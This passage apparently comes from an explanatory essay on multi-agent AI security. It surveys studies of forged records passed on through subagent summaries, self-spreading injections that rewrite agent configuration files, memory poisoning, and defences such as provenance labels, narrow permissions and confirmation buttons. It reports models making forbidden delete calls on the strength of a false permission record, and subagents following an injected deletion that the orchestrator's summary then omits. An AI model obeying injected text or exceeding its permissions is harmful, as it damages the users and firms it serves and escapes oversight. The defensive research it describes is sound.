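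The 31 deletions are a rough measure of how models behave, based on three models and a handful of different requests. The models carried out 74% of the deletions requested in the hostile record and 80% of those the owner had approved. The monitor followed its policy in both cases, because the token allowed deletions in that folder regardless of who wanted them.

In another of Leong's tests, the system prompt allowed the model only to read files, but the user asked it to delete one. The models made a delete call in 53 of 150 trials when a stored record falsely claimed that permissions had been temporarily raised, but never when the record only gave a practical reason for the deletion. The false claim works like the notice about the €10,000 limit. However, GPT-4.1-mini made 50 of the 53 calls, GPT-5.1 made three and GPT-5.5 made none, so newer models may be much harder to fool this way.

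Leong also trained probes on four open models to test whether their activations encoded where a text came from. The probes identified the source format (system, user, retrieved document or memory) with 97.5% to 100% accuracy. Accuracy was near its ceiling by the first layer, which suggests that the probes mostly relied on the chat template's markers and positions. When Leong removed the markers, accuracy fell to chance. In a stricter test that held format and position constant, a probe perfectly separated "I am instructing you" from "I hereby order", although both had the same source, so it relied at least partly on wording. In 1,895 trials, changing the activations along the source direction never changed whether a model mentioned the deletion tool. These results provide no evidence that the models represent authority, though they don't rule it out.

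### Summaries that lose the warning signs

The subagent's situation in the invoice case resembles an experiment that Wang and Mannby (2026) ran on two commercial coding agents in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*. They asked the agents questions about 180 invented facts and put the answers in a store of files, alongside forged records that gave wrong answers. A careful reader could spot the forgeries because they predated the records they supposedly corrected and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

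In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Claude Opus 5 and the weaker subagent was Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, they were GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. The table gives the number of facts, out of 180, on which the system accepted the forged answer:

| Who read the files | Claude Code, five forged documents | Codex, one forged archivist's note |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator | 1 | 0 |
| The weaker model working alone | 136 | 58 |
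| The weaker model, reporting to the orchestrator | 75 | 44 |
| An equally strong model, reporting to the orchestrator | 0 | 1 |

When Opus 5 read the forged files itself, it pointed out the missing reference line every time. Haiku's summaries mentioned it in only 96 of 180 cases. Opus accepted the false answer in 21 of the 96 cases where the summary included the warning, and in 54 of the 84 where it didn't. Wang and Mannby caution that this is a correlation, and with the archivist's note the missing warning did not predict the errors. Even so, using a weaker reader has a large overall effect.

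A stronger reader helps only if the forgery contains something to notice. When Wang and Mannby removed the signs of forgery from one kind of forged message, Opus accepted it in 175 of 180 cases when reading it directly, without a subagent. They also found that both products resisted explicit instructions addressed to automated readers but accepted plain records. Anthropic's rule that an orchestrator should treat a subagent's output as information, not instructions, therefore offers limited protection here, because a forgery can succeed with false information alone. The forged notice is recognizable because it appears in a supplier's email, but a short summary can easily leave that out.

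Even when nobody is attacking the system, a summary can keep an authorisation but drop the fact that it was unverified. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) measured how often this happens. Summarisers did it 10% to 13% of the time, and small models compressing an agent's memory did it 36% to 90% of the time, depending on the model.

A second subagent is a poor safeguard if it reads the same hostile text. In one case from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), an orchestrator sent one subagent to fetch advice from a web page and another to verify the result. The page also contained an instruction to delete a file, and both subagents followed it. The orchestrator then presented their summary of the page without mentioning the deletion.

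### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

An injection can also tell each agent to pass it on. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) showed that attacks on the messages agents use to coordinate could succeed where ordinary injections failed against the same models. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a self-copying attack on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents. A message from an infected agent persuades another agent to add instructions to its own configuration file. OpenClaw loads that file into the system prompt whenever the agent starts, which puts the attacker's text in the place meant for the owner's instructions.

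The attack installed itself, ran and spread in 63% of 2,250 trials with five models. In chains of up to five further agents, it reached an average of 3.0 to 4.8 agents, depending on how it travelled. It survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this. It reached the fewest agents when each had to pass on the instructions in its own words, partly because agents tended to restate a "coordinator's directive" as a peer's suggestion. Retelling can therefore weaken a claim of authority, although in Wang and Mannby's tests it removed the reasons for doubt.

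These rates partly reflect OpenClaw's design. Isolating the agent in a sandbox, which the framework already supported, stopped the attack completely, but none of the public configurations Zhang and colleagues examined enabled the controls that would break the cycle.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that spread by persuasion and found some grounds for optimism. In one experiment with a team of six coding agents, an ideology of AI supremacy took hold among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones such as a love of whales, and a brief warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune. The researchers consider the risk real but currently limited. However, a warning about ideas that include a request to spread them may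 do little against a false payment limit, because the limit contains no request and an agent passes it on as part of an ordinary report.

### Memory that outlives its source

An agent's memory is like a subagent's summary that arrives weeks later, when nobody can ask what it was based on. Agents that run for a long time also have to summarise their own conversations to free up space in their context window. According to *Compaction Laundering* (2026), some coding agents first turn the conversation into plain text, with each speaker's role written as an ordinary word. If a file contains a fake line from the user, the summary can then include it as something the user said. The four agents that kept roles as separate data did not have this problem, so programmers can fix it.

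Most memory poisoning doesn't require that mistake. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user likes outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, while one that stores the claim as a user preference might leak every later invoice.

They tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna by placing hostile text in a single tool result at the start of a series of tasks. The table gives the share of series in which the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session:

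| Memory system | Basic attack | Attack tuned to the memory system |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Memora | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| Graphiti | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 14.5% | 39.8% |

If the agent acts on the false entry, the memory system may also record that action, so in the next session the agent finds both the original entry and an apparent precedent for following it. A record of the agent's own past behaviour looks more trustworthy than a stranger's email, even though the email caused that behaviour. Filling the memory beforehand with about 50 harmless conversations made the attacks less effective. Every attack on Letta then failed, but with Memora the attacker still succeeded in 45% of a different, longer set of series.

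*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared two agent frameworks, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running gpt-oss-120b. On average, 50.46% of attacks got a false entry into memory, and 41.05% of those entries affected a later session. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw but 43% for Hermes. Hermes saves information more freely and puts its memory in the system prompt at the start of each session, while the version of OpenClaw tested retrieved memories only when the agent chose to search. Neither framework reliably recorded where an entry came from.

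Models may act on a stored request even if it doesn't claim authority. In one of Leong's tests, where nothing prohibited deletion, all ten models acted on a casual note from a colleague asking them to clear out old files, in 71 to 150 of 150 trials depending on the model.

ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint in which a travel assistant stored a fake provider from a web page and later recommended it. An invoice assistant could remember a fake supplier in the same way. A firm using such an assistant should therefore keep its supplier records in a database that the assistant cannot change, and never use the assistant's memory in place of those records.

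### Keeping the origin attached

One remedy is to keep provenance labels like those of FIDES attached through every summary and into memory, so that the orchestrator's software would not set a new limit based on the subagent's summary.

Information needs to keep the label of its original source at every step. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), the attack always succeeded when false information passed through a trusted tool and took on its trust level, but never when the information kept its original label. Adding labels later is no substitute. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) found that filtering memory after an ordinary summary failed because the summary had already lost the source. Writing the source into the text for the model to read also failed unless software checked it before the system acted.

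Labels lead the agent to reject some true information. If a supplier emails a correct change of address, the agent will ignore it until a trusted person confirms it.

Software can try to be more selective by working out which parts of an output came from which source. NeuroTaint, described in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), does this by comparing wording and meaning, and found 93.5% of the flows in a benchmark its developers built. But it missed the rest, and an attacker could look for wording that it misses, so this approach loses the guarantee of catching every flow.

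A simpler remedy is to pass on the original record along with the report. Wang and Mannby gave five strong models a report from an agent that an attacker had deceived, and the models repeated the report's errors in 751 of 757 cases. When the models also received the original record, they made no errors. In a separate test with a coding agent, requiring the subagent to quote the original reduced false answers from 15 in 40 to 3, and warning that the files might be unreliable reduced them to 1.

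This seems to conflict with Willison's dual-model pattern, which keeps the original email away from the model with tools. An operator can satisfy both by using a strong model as the quarantined one and having it report the source of each claim. The operator then loses the savings from a cheaper subagent, which Wang and Mannby put at up to tenfold per token.

### Permission for one action

Leong's token allowed any deletion in a folder. A token for one named file would have prevented the hostile record from redirecting the deletion to another file. *DelegateGuard* (2026) goes further, tying each permission to a purpose, an operation, a type of data, a destination and a limit on further delegation. As in Rajagopalan and Rao's scheme, an agent that passes on a permission can narrow it but not widen it.

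For the invoice assistant, a permission might cover a single payment of €980 before Friday to the account on file for one supplier. An injection could not use it to pay €4,800 or to send money to another account.

Somebody has to know the details beforehand, but the clerk asks the assistant to deal with the new invoices because the clerk hasn't read them yet. The firm can issue a broad permission, such as paying known suppliers up to €1,000, and accept that an attacker may misuse it through an injection. Or it can have a person read each bill and then issue a narrow permission, which removes much of the reason for having an assistant. *DelegateGuard* relies on a trusted component to turn the user's request into a permission. If that component is a language model, it can misjudge what the user meant, but it should at least make that judgment before any hostile text arrives.

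### Asking someone who has the authority

The assistant can also stop and ask for confirmation, but this takes up people's attention and works only if the person it asks has the relevant authority. The clerk may approve the €4,800 payment but cannot raise the limit, so the clerk's confirmation would not validate the forged notice. The host has to look for a signed notice from the operator's control panel instead.

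A user's answer also has to apply to one specific action. Dash and colleagues tested injections that wait for the user to say something like "yes" to a different question, then treat that as permission to save a false entry. These were the most successful attacks on OpenClaw, entering memory in 68% of cases. An approval button in the payment software, tied to one amount and one account, prevents a "yes" from being misapplied in this way.

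Some decisions still require a judgment about what people want. Suppose a known supplier bills a firm €980 for work that nobody ordered. The email is authentic, the account matches the firm's records, the amount is under the limit, and the clerk has asked the assistant to deal with new invoices. If the firm keeps purchase orders, software can refuse the payment because no order matches the bill. If it doesn't, the assistant has to ask the clerk or guess whether the clerk would want to pay.
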